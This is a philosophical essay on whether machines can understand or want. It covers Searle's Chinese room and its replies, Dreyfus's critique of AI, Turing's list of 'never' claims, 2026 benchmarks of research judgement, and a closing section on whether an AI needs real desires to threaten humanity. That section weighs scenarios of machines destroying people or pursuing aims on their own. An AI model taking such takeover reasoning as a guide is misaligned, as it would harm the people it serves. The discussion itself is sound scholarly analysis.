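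To test strong AI, Searle asked what it would be like if his own mind worked that way. He knows no Chinese, and he imagined being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch purely by their shapes, and a third batch, with rules for handing symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers to those are equally good. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

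Searle has the same program, input and output as the computer. If he doesn't come to understand Chinese by running the program, he argues, neither does a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a short version of the argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

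Searle denied only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines, and he thought an artificial machine might think too. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, since a brain is one at some level of description. His argument would still hold if a data centre understood Chinese through some physical property of its chips, although he considered that scientifically out of the question.

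### The third axiom

Ten years later, in Scientific American, Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as numbered axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal. Their rules pick out symbols by shape and take no account of meaning.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, a property that philosophers call intentionality.
3. "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics."

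Searle concluded from these premises that programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. He used "syntax" to mean the form of symbols and "semantics" to mean their meaning.

None of the axioms is about what anybody can or cannot imagine, so by the sorting test this is a conceptual proof. Searle himself insisted on this, saying that his argument had nothing to do with common sense. But the third axiom is very close to the conclusion, and somebody who believes in strong AI will not accept it without an argument. If the only reason to accept it is that Searle looks around the room and finds no understanding there, then his proof rests on a failure to conceive, as Leibniz's mill argument does.

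One of Searle's other reasons was that, at one level, the axiom is true by definition, because "syntax" means elements that have no meaning of their own. That is correct, but it doesn't settle much. Two properties can be different by definition even if anything with the first also has the second. For example, the definition of an arrangement of roof slates doesn't mention rain, but the right arrangement keeps rain out.

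His better reason is that trying to imagine the axiom false leads to a problem. Suppose that shuffling the symbols did amount to thinking in Chinese. Searle could treat the same symbols as moves in a game of chess, and a woman looking in through the window could read them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the shuffling favours one of these meanings over the others, so the shuffling alone cannot give the symbols their meaning.

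This reason does not depend on what we can imagine. A program that adds one whenever a switch closes could be counting sheep or cars, and studying the program alone will not reveal which. Searle's point here is well supported, because anyone can check it without sharing his intuitions about the Chinese room.

But the example also suggests that what the switch is connected to could settle the meaning. If it is attached to the gate of a sheepfold, the program is counting sheep. Searle would reply that it counts sheep only for the farmer, who uses it that way. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with him that when people use an adding machine, the people do the adding.

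Searle also claimed that there is no limit to the interpretations an observer could give. In the 1990s he went further and said that somebody could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Ned Block, David Chalmers and John Haugeland objected that a real computer, unlike a wall, reliably goes through the right steps and would have gone through different ones if the input had been different. Their objection limits what counts as running a program, but it doesn't refute the chess example, because it doesn't show that a running program has only one possible meaning.

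### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, which includes him, the rule book, the symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

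The argument's weak step is the inference from "I don't understand" to "nothing in me understands". Jack Copeland observes that when somebody catches a cricket ball, parts of the brain solve tensor equations, though the catcher may have no idea how to solve one. David Cole adds that if people asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the replies would express somebody else's memories and opinions, not Searle's. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's, and that Searle's not understanding Chinese is no evidence against such a mind.

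Searle had considered a version of this. He replied that the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the dispute is over whether the Chinese part knows more than that. He also wrote that he could hardly imagine how anyone outside the grip of an ideology would find it plausible that a man and some bits of paper together understand Chinese. That reports a failure to conceive and adds nothing to the argument about memorising. His critics, however, have shown only that there *could* be understanding somewhere other than in the man. Searle was right that they need a separate reason to think there is any, and that good answers are not obviously such a reason, because he was disputing whether good answers are enough.

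Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that one controlling a robot with a camera and arms could understand, because its symbol for hamburgers would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that this only gives the man in the room more symbols to process. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know either fact. Searle added that the critics' reply gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on more than manipulating symbols.

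Jerry Fodor thought Searle had shown only that having a man pass symbols along is the wrong way to connect them to the world. Other ways might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which would. If a symbol's meaning depends on how it is connected to the world, we shouldn't expect the man to find that meaning by examining the symbol. Similarly, a photograph of Alan Turing is still a photograph of Turing even if the person holding it doesn't know whom it shows.

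Searle's point about giving up strong AI is correct, but it considerably weakens a sceptic's case against takeover. The third axiom concerns syntax "by itself", whereas the systems that people worry about have cameras, internet connections and bank accounts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rule book without knowing what the robot is doing. The destruction would still happen, even though Searle would be innocent because the rampage was not his act.

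Another reply has the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man doing this with water pipes, one connection for each synapse, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. The man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese now adds little support, because he is only turning taps. The argument rests instead on the conviction that plumbing doesn't understand, which is the same kind of intuition that Leibniz's mill relies on.

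### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, published alongside Searle's 1990 article, attacked the third axiom by building a parallel argument about light.

| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Form alone neither is content nor suffices for it | Forces alone neither are luminance nor suffice for it |
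| Conclusion | Programs neither are minds nor suffice for them | Electricity and magnetism neither are light nor suffice for it |

In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested, correctly, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic might have answered him by having a man wave a magnet about in a dark room. On Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so the critic declares it inconceivable that moving forces around could ever make light. The man does produce waves, but he moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for the waves to be visible. If he pumps it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, while the eye responds only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

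The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They also allowed that his third axiom might be true, but denied that he was in a position to know it. They thought he had mistaken the limits of his imagination for the limits of reality. They compared him to George Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that waves in the air could be sound, and to Blake and Goethe, who could not conceive that small particles were enough to make up light.

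Searle replied that the analogy fails. Physicists explain light by the physical powers of electromagnetic waves, but symbols have no physical powers. A 1 can be a voltage, a pebble or a mark on paper. It only helps bring about the next step of the program, so scientists have nothing more to discover about it. The Churchlands may have meant the hardware, which does have physical powers, such as giving off heat and a hum. But if the hardware produces the understanding, strong AI is false, because strong AI holds that the hardware makes no difference.

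This is a good reply to anybody who expects symbols to give off meaning, but it overlooks the possibility that understanding depends on the organisation a program gives to whatever runs it. Chips and beer cans that run the same program go through the same pattern of causes and effects, and that pattern is concrete without being peculiar to one material. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could answer that a cake also needs particular ingredients, such as flour. The dispute is essentially about whether understanding needs particular materials, as a cake does, or only the right pattern, as a tune does on any instrument, and neither room thought experiment settles it.

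The luminous room does succeed against part of Searle's case. Maxwell's critic defended the third axiom by pointing to a dark room, which was no support because the critic didn't know what to look for. Searle would be in the same position if he had only the sight of a man shuffling symbols. But he also has his argument about chess and the stock market. Nothing in the luminous room corresponds to that argument, so the Churchlands' parallel doesn't answer it.

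Searle later tied meaning to consciousness, arguing that only states that are conscious, or could become so, are genuinely about anything. He made this claim in a book that Paul Churchland reviewed for the London Review of Books in 1994. Churchland accused Searle of assuming what he had to prove, and again cited light, which also seems utterly unlike the oscillating fields it consists of. A reader, William Dowling, wrote in to defend Searle, arguing that physics can fully explain a sunset but that somebody's consciousness of the sunset still has to be explained.

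### Millions of fast operations

In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett used Descartes as an example of the failure of imagination he warned against. Descartes could conceive of a machine that uttered words, and even one that cried out when touched, but he was certain that no machine could rearrange its words to answer whatever people said. The machines he knew were clockwork, and he could see that a thousand or even ten thousand tiny gears would not be enough. According to Dennett, a million gears spinning millions of times a second was "not a thinkable thought" for Descartes. The idea contains no contradiction, but Descartes would have had no way to take it seriously.

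Dennett thought the difficulty lay in telling real proofs of impossibility from "mere failures of imagination". Philosophers try to do this with more argument, while AI researchers build the machine and see whether it works. Language models have refuted Descartes's claim that no machine could answer whatever people say to it. A working machine can't refute Searle in the same way, because he granted from the start that it would answer perfectly.

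Dennett's warning applies better to how people picture the room, which tends to be as a man with some baskets and a book. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker can do arithmetic in Chinese with any numbers, so the room must be able to do so too. A book that listed the sum of every pair of numbers below 10,000 would need a hundred million entries and still wouldn't cover larger numbers, so the rules have to include a method of adding. People also imagine the room working much too fast. In Huemer's version, one reply takes a million years. If a computer needs one second, the person is slower by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³, not so far from the factor by which the Churchlands' magnet is too slow.

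Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out in time what is happening around it isn't intelligent in practice. Searle's defenders reply that speed does not create meaning. Tim Maudlin, who does not defend the Chinese room argument, makes the same point. He argues that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

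Searle also said that adding more people would not produce understanding. He imagined a gym full of English speakers, each doing the job of a nerve cell. One man could do all their calculations in sequence, he argued, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by computing, they don't either. The Churchlands answered that no single cell in a brain understands English, and that a fair simulation would take 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths.

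The defenders are right that nobody has explained how faster or more numerous steps would turn symbol shuffling into meaning, but Dennett doesn't need that explanation. On the evidential thesis, failing to conceive of something is weak evidence against it when the false-alarm rate is high, and the rate must be high when what people picture is wrong by a factor of a trillion. This criticism doesn't apply to the argument about chess and the stock market, because a fast program can be reinterpreted as easily as a slow one.

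### The argument applied to language models

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper could dismiss the Chinese room as science fiction, because no program came close to conversing like a native speaker. Programs now do, and developers make them by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until it predicts text well, not by writing a rule book. Kim (2026) argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the room is persuasive because we picture a person following fixed rules, and that it becomes less persuasive when machines no longer fit that picture. This is a fair criticism of the story but a weaker one of Searle's axioms, because a language model is still a computation that a patient person could do by hand.

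Several philosophers have tried to rebuild Searle's argument without the Chinese room. Nissani's *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that an inherent ambiguity prevents language models from attaching their words to definite concepts, which is close to Searle's point about chess. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only when the right intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Their argument then depends on the reason a model could not intend anything, which is nearly the same question as whether it could want anything. Krzanowski's *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (2025) uses the case of copying hieroglyphs to argue that being conscious would not be enough for a model to mean anything.

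*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces another line of argument. Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict what two people write to each other, but has never seen the things they write about. They concluded that a system trained on the form of language alone cannot learn meaning, however large it is. Their claim is better defined than Searle's but also easier to avoid, because many newer models train on pictures and sound as well as text.

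Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument because they do map words to meanings. Searle would say that models only map words to more symbols. Philosophers who think a concept gets its meaning from its links with other concepts will find the article's argument more convincing than those who think a concept needs links with the world.

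Asking language models whether they understand doesn't settle the question. In 2024 ChatGPT told the Stanford Encyclopedia's contributor that it understood English, and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". It then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contains plenty of people saying each of these things, so it could have produced these answers whether or not it understood them.

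The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies an awkward consequence of Searle's position. If a system used language as well as people do in every context, and our only reason to deny that it really understood was a thought experiment, then real understanding would be undetectable and would have no effect on what the system did. Searle could accept most of that, since his room was always supposed to give perfect answers. But his 2014 conclusion that superintelligent computers would pose no threat of their own needs a further premise about desire. Without that premise the conclusion doesn't follow, because the room's answer to a question about how to shut down a power grid would work just as well whether or not anything in the room understood it.

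## Dreyfus's argument that a program cannot have human skill or judgement

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers would go on failing at things most people do without effort, such as following a conversation or spotting a friend in a crowd. Searle, by contrast, granted from the start that a program might answer every question perfectly. Dreyfus's prediction could be checked against later machines, so his argument is a good test of how far to trust claims that no machine could do something.

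The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who was a computer specialist there. Dreyfus was to assess the AI research that Newell and Simon were leading at RAND. Brey (2001) says that Dreyfus gave them credit for getting computers to solve certain kinds of problem, but thought their approach to intelligence was mistaken.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began by comparing promises with results. Along with his forecast about chess, Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value. In October 1960, the chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, but programs still could not use context to choose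 the right word. Dreyfus found that in one field after another, programs quickly succeeded with easy cases and then stalled. He remarked that by the researchers' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

### The problem of deciding what is relevant

Dreyfus thought the stalls had a common cause. One of Simon's experimental subjects, thinking aloud over a chess position, noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and then worked through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. But he thought the player had noticed the rook by "zeroing in" on it, without checking the pieces one by one. People are dimly aware of much more than they attend to, as when someone notices a clock only because it has stopped ticking. Dreyfus argued that this marginal awareness draws a player's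 attention to whatever matters.

A program, as Dreyfus understood it, has nothing similar, because it can only use facts it has as explicit data. His example is betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just fought with the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, because nobody can list them all. If it left some out, it would sometimes miss the decisive one.

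A programmer might add another program to pick out the relevant facts, but that program also requires a standard of relevance, so it seems to require a further program, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have needs, which often begin as a vague unease. They find out what they needed when something relieves the unease, so they don't have to start with an exact goal. He saw a similar problem in language. Each word's meaning depends on the words around it, so a program that had to settle every meaning first could never start. People leave meanings a little vague and make them only as precise as the situation requires.

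This is an impressive account of why the programs of 1965 failed, but it doesn't prove that no program could succeed. Most people who bet on the race wouldn't know about the goldenrod either. At most, the argument shows that a machine will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, and the machine might still do better nearly every time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, make the same point about a proof that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. That proof doesn't rule out a program that outperforms people in every situation people ever meet.

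### Four assumptions, the background and the body

In 1972 Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why researchers had stayed so confident in spite of these difficulties. He attributed four assumptions to them:

- biological: at some level, the brain works through on/off operations, like a computer's switches;
- psychological: the mind processes bits of information by following formal rules;
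- epistemological: logical relations can express everything that anyone knows;
- ontological: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another, so a list of them could include everything that intelligent behaviour requires.

Dreyfus complained that researchers treated these assumptions as axioms when each was only a hypothesis. One can also be false while another is true. A cyclist stays upright without calculating, yet a physicist can write equations that describe how the cyclist balances. Somebody could therefore reject the psychological assumption and still hope to program the cyclist's skill, so Dreyfus had to attack the epistemological assumption too.

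Dreyfus's main objection was that people understand facts and rules against a background of know-how that nobody could write down completely. The rule "stand at a polite distance" only helps someone who can already tell how far that is in a lift, a hospital ward or a noisy bar. If the programmer adds a rule for each of these places, applying the new rules takes more know-how. Dreyfus pointed to a program by Ross Quillian that stored the meanings of 50 to 60 words. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, estimated that it held a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million, but he admitted that such programs bogged down as their files grew. Dreyfus took this slowdown as a sign that people don't store what they know as separate facts at all.

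Dreyfus also thought that intelligence requires a body, and that researchers had left the body out. They had to explain intelligence without it because computers had none, and he saw this as continuing a tradition from Plato to Descartes that regarded the body as an obstacle to reason. Someone who feels for a light switch in a dark hotel room is using a skill, and would struggle to state any rules for it. This argument doesn't exclude robots, and Dreyfus wrote only that computers had no bodies "at this stage at least".

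### Applying the sorting test

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert argued that whenever Dreyfus could not imagine how a particular method would do a job, he concluded that no method could. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by going through the whole list. But if the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the item, and repeat. For a million items, that takes about 20 steps.

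Dreyfus's discussion of the rook supports the accusation. He asked whether the player could have checked each enemy piece and its possible defenders, and answered "Impossible!" The enemy has at most 16 pieces, so there are at most 240 pairs of a piece and a possible defender to check, which was not much work for a computer even in 1965. Dreyfus may well be right that people don't find undefended rooks this way, but that is no reason to think a machine couldn't. Papert warned against using introspection to decide what machines must do. He added that it is not even a good guide to brains, since a clear blue sky doesn't look like a mosaic, although the retina that detects it is one.

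Most of Dreyfus's case, however, does not depend on appeals to imagination. Papert found three claims in it: that digital computers are limited in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close. The last two are inductions, and Dreyfus presented them that way. He wrote that only experiments could determine how far faster machines and better programs would get. Papert's best reply was that Dreyfus ignored size, since a task that one computer cannot do may be manageable for another with a million times the capacity.

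Dreyfus tried to prove that digital computers are limited in principle. He argued that everyday intelligence requires a tolerance of ambiguity, and that a digital computer lacks this tolerance "by definition". He allowed that an entirely different sort of machine might have it, so he was not arguing that no machine could be intelligent. The premise about computers is the weak one. Papert replied that a symbol can be definite in form while what it stands for is not. A computer whose switches are all either on or off can therefore run a program that leaves the meaning of a word unsettled. The program can store the exact number 0.7 to record that "bank" probably means a riverside, and lower it when the next sentence mentions a loan.

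### Whether learned networks refuted Dreyfus

Dreyfus divided intelligent activities into four kinds and gave a verdict on each, so his predictions are easy to compare with what happened.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Word-by-word translation, learning nonsense syllables | Programmable | Programs already did these |
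| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading typed pages | Programmable | Programs soon did all of these well |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, hard theorems | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016 |
| Everyday activity without exact rules | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | No program possible | Language models converse and translate |

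Papert enjoyed reporting that a chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Dreyfus rightly protested that he had not said a computer would never play chess. He had said that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that claim was becoming outdated.

The successes with language matter more, because Dreyfus had claimed that no program for a digital computer could achieve them. He and his brother later described AI as a contest between two schools. The first used logic to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the second used statistics to simulate interacting nerve cells and took learning as its model. Today's language models come from the second school.

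On one reading, these learned networks refuted Dreyfus, because they run on ordinary digital computers and he had written that machines with such everyday abilities "could not be digital computers". On another reading, the networks succeeded because their developers dropped the rules he attacked. Nobody tells a network which facts bear on a horse race, and training adjusts its numbers until it responds to whatever helps predict the result. In 1965 Dreyfus had quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether anyone could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". In 1972 he remarked that a program could simulate a network of nerve cells without containing any of the rules of thumb he objected to.

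Dreyfus was right about why hand-written rules kept failing, but he mistakenly applied his arguments to everything a digital computer could run. The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1950) had already drawn the distinction he needed, between rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", and laws of behaviour, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, since even traffic lights can go wrong and show red and green together, but it doesn't follow that no laws govern what people do. Similarly, a language model follows exact laws of arithmetic at every step, although nobody has given it a rule of conduct for every conversation.

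Chess fits less well with the view that Dreyfus was vindicated. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, relied mainly on counting out possible moves and replies, at roughly 200 million positions a second. A human player considers fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move, according to the evidence Dreyfus quoted. The programmers thus won with the kind of method Dreyfus had expected to stall. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that won at Go in 2016, is closer to his description of a human player, because it used learned networks to pick out promising moves and then a search to count out their consequences.

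Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially for an outsider with no training in AI. They fault him for taking the predictions to extremes and for not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods. His critics made a similar mistake. Even if they were sure his conclusion was too strong, they could have checked whether his diagnosis was right.

### Turing's list of things machines could never do

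Fifteen years before Dreyfus's report, Turing had collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noticed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and suggested that they were generalising without realising it. They had seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concluded that all machines must be like this. Turing compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

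Mill had explained inconceivability by habit in much the same way, but Turing also gave a reason to expect future machines to be different. He attributed many of the limitations to most machines' small storage, and storage was growing. If he is right, someone who can't conceive of a machine with a sense of humour is generalising from the machines they have seen, without saying so. Those machines may still be a useful guide, and sceptics who judged by the machines of 1965 would have forecast the next ten years better than Simon did. But they are a poor guide to machines that differ from them in whatever caused the limitation.

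Turing also thought that many items on the list were disguised claims about consciousness. When someone describes a mechanical method by which a machine could do one of these things, objectors tend to dismiss the method as too "base" to count. Objectors who react this way wanted more than the behaviour all along. Machines now learn from experience and, by most ordinary standards, use words properly. But people can agree that a chatbot's message to a grieving widow was well judged and still disagree about whether the chatbot was being kind.

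Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that some AI optimists and some critics now add taste to the list of uniquely human traits that nobody can teach a machine. Anthropic had just described a new model as "more tasteful", and a spokesperson explained that its work came closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great. Researchers can test for taste in that sense, but someone who thinks taste requires enjoying the work will not accept the test.

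### Research judgement and physical skill in 2026

No computer proved an important new theorem within the ten years Simon predicted, but by the end of 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Others can check a proof line by line. Deciding what to investigate is closer to what Dreyfus meant by judgement, because there is no list of the relevant considerations.

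*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement on eight AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The study compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem, so a model that needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was on average 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The figure for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03.

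A program can therefore judge which experiment to run next, at least on problems like these. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with a quick and reliable score. When they hid the score on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this result is not evidence of a human advantage.

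*TasteVal* gave the models their problems in advance. Models have done less well when they had to decide what was worth doing:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the research that human communities in the same areas pursued, and the agents fell well short. They had less trouble finding the general directions than turning them into the concrete approaches that people went on to use. A good idea that nobody has pursued would count as a miss in this comparison, so it may underrate the agents.
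- Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose and rank experiments based on seven recent papers. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than just taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.
- Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers would agree with its answers 77 per cent of the time. The best model in the test agreed 60 per cent of the time, and a coin would manage 50.

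These scores show that current models have some research judgement, but it is uneven. They don't indicate a permanent limit, since the experimental efficiency Jaffe and Sherburn measured had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

AI has gained physical skill more slowly than skill with words, as Dreyfus's emphasis on the body would suggest. Armstrong and colleagues cite an old AI principle that what is easy for a person is hard for a computer, because moving and perceiving take far more computation than abstract reasoning. Dreyfus once argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for table tennis. Papert answered that this was a routine engineering question, and robots have since beaten human amateurs. But table tennis has a standard table and fixed rules. Clearing up a stranger's kitchen is closer to what Dreyfus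 had in mind, and robots are still much less dependable at such work than language models are with text.

### What the record is worth

People remember failed claims that "no machine could" do something more than correct ones, so the examples above can make such claims seem less reliable than they are. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of a plane for ten people that nobody would ever build a bigger one. People repeat remarks like this because they are funny, while correct claims of impossibility rarely make a good anecdote. Physicists say that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, and nobody has. Papert gave the example that no computer can have a general procedure for deciding which formulas of standard logic are valid, a claim that has lasted because it rests on a proof.

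A subtler bias against the sceptics comes from the form of their claims. A reader of *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of the discussion of Dreyfus, pointed out that "never" is testable but "ever" is not. One machine that does X refutes the claim that no machine ever will, but no amount of waiting confirms it. Suppose sceptics make 20 such claims and half are true. Machines may eventually refute the ten false ones, but the ten true ones can never be confirmed, so the record would show only refutations even though the sceptics were right half the time.

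Predictions with dates can fail in either direction, so they give a fairer comparison, and the optimists' dated predictions did badly. Simon missed his deadline. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, said hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. Turing's forecast that by 2000 machines would fool people about 30 per cent of the time in a test of conversation was also too early. The history of AI therefore gives reason to distrust confident dates as well as confident claims of "never".

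Selection also means that a collection of famous mistakes can't be used to calculate the false-alarm rate, on which premise 2 depends. Still, chess, Go, translation and the choice of experiments are varied enough to suggest that the rate is high when the question is whether a machine could perform some task. Planning a complicated campaign is also a task, so a sceptic who can't see how an AI could do it should take this record seriously.

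This history is harder to apply to claims about wanting, because the result of a chess game shows who won but not whether the winner wanted to win. A sceptic can accept every result and still deny that any of the machines wanted anything. Searle's argument is as hard to test, but Armstrong and colleagues tried to draw predictions from the intuitions behind it. They inferred that the symbol-manipulating programs of 1980 would fail, which they did, and that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to build a machine that passed for human than a team using standard programming. In 2014 they thought it too early to judge the second prediction. Language models have since done well on ordinary chips, so the prediction looks wrong if "brain-like" refers to the material, and partly right if it refers to the way a network is organised.

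Someone who says that no program could want anything might make the same kind of prediction, for example that no program will ever pursue an aim for weeks and find new routes when somebody blocks the old ones. The record of such predictions about chess, Go and translation gives good reason to doubt this one. If they reply that no performance would count as wanting, then that record is not evidence against their claim, and they can't cite the failures of past machines to support it.

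## Whether a dangerous machine needs real desires

In 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Searle answered that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so nobody needs to fear that they will rise up by themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the review at length in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Searle's reasoning comes to this:

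1. A superintelligence that set out on its own to destroy us would need a malicious motivation.
2. That motivation would have to be real. Behaving as if it had one would not be enough.
3. Nothing has real motivation without consciousness.
4. Computers are not conscious.
5. So no computer will set out on its own to destroy us.

By the sorting test, this is a conceptual proof. Premise 4 rests on the Chinese room and applies to computers as people now build them. Searle thought engineers might one day duplicate the brain's power to produce consciousness, as an artificial heart duplicates a real heart's power to pump blood. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he contrasted this with a computer model of a heart, which doesn't pump blood. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine supports Searle by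 arguing that a mouse can feel fear and want food while a laptop apparently can't, so consciousness doesn't seem to come automatically with processing power.

Searle accepted that unconscious machines can be deadly, and he could easily imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill every human in sight. He denied only that a machine could do this on its own, and "on its own" is ambiguous. If it means "out of a desire that the machine really has", his conclusion follows from his premises but makes nobody safer. If it means "without being told to", his conclusion would be very reassuring, but his premises don't support it.

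"Motivation" is ambiguous in a similar way. In an earlier exchange with Searle, Chalmers suggested that many mental terms have a strong reading that requires consciousness and a weak one that doesn't. Subliminal perception, for example, is perception only in the weak sense. Premise 3 is plausible for motivation in the strong sense, but anyone defending premise 2 must then explain why a machine with motivation only in the weak sense would be harmless.

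### Brooks, Boden and Andreessen

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that deep learning doesn't give a machine any intent or overarching goals. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition. It can find its way around moved furniture and circles wherever it detects dirt, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. Brooks thought an AI would need intent and an understanding of human motives to be evil to people, and he expected such an AI to take centuries.

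Brooks was making a forecast, not claiming that machines could never have volition. Part of the forecast already looks too pessimistic, since language models can explain what houses are for and why people like them clean.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought machines would never want to take over because they don't care. In *Robot says*, she described AI systems as things "for which nothing matters". Living creatures have to find resources to stay alive, and she thought needs like these, together with social life, give people their motives. In the interview *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018), she said that machines "don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do", but added that they might solve the problems people give them in ways that don't suit us. Such solutions could do great harm even if the machine that found them cared about nothing.

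In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that evolution has primed living things to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

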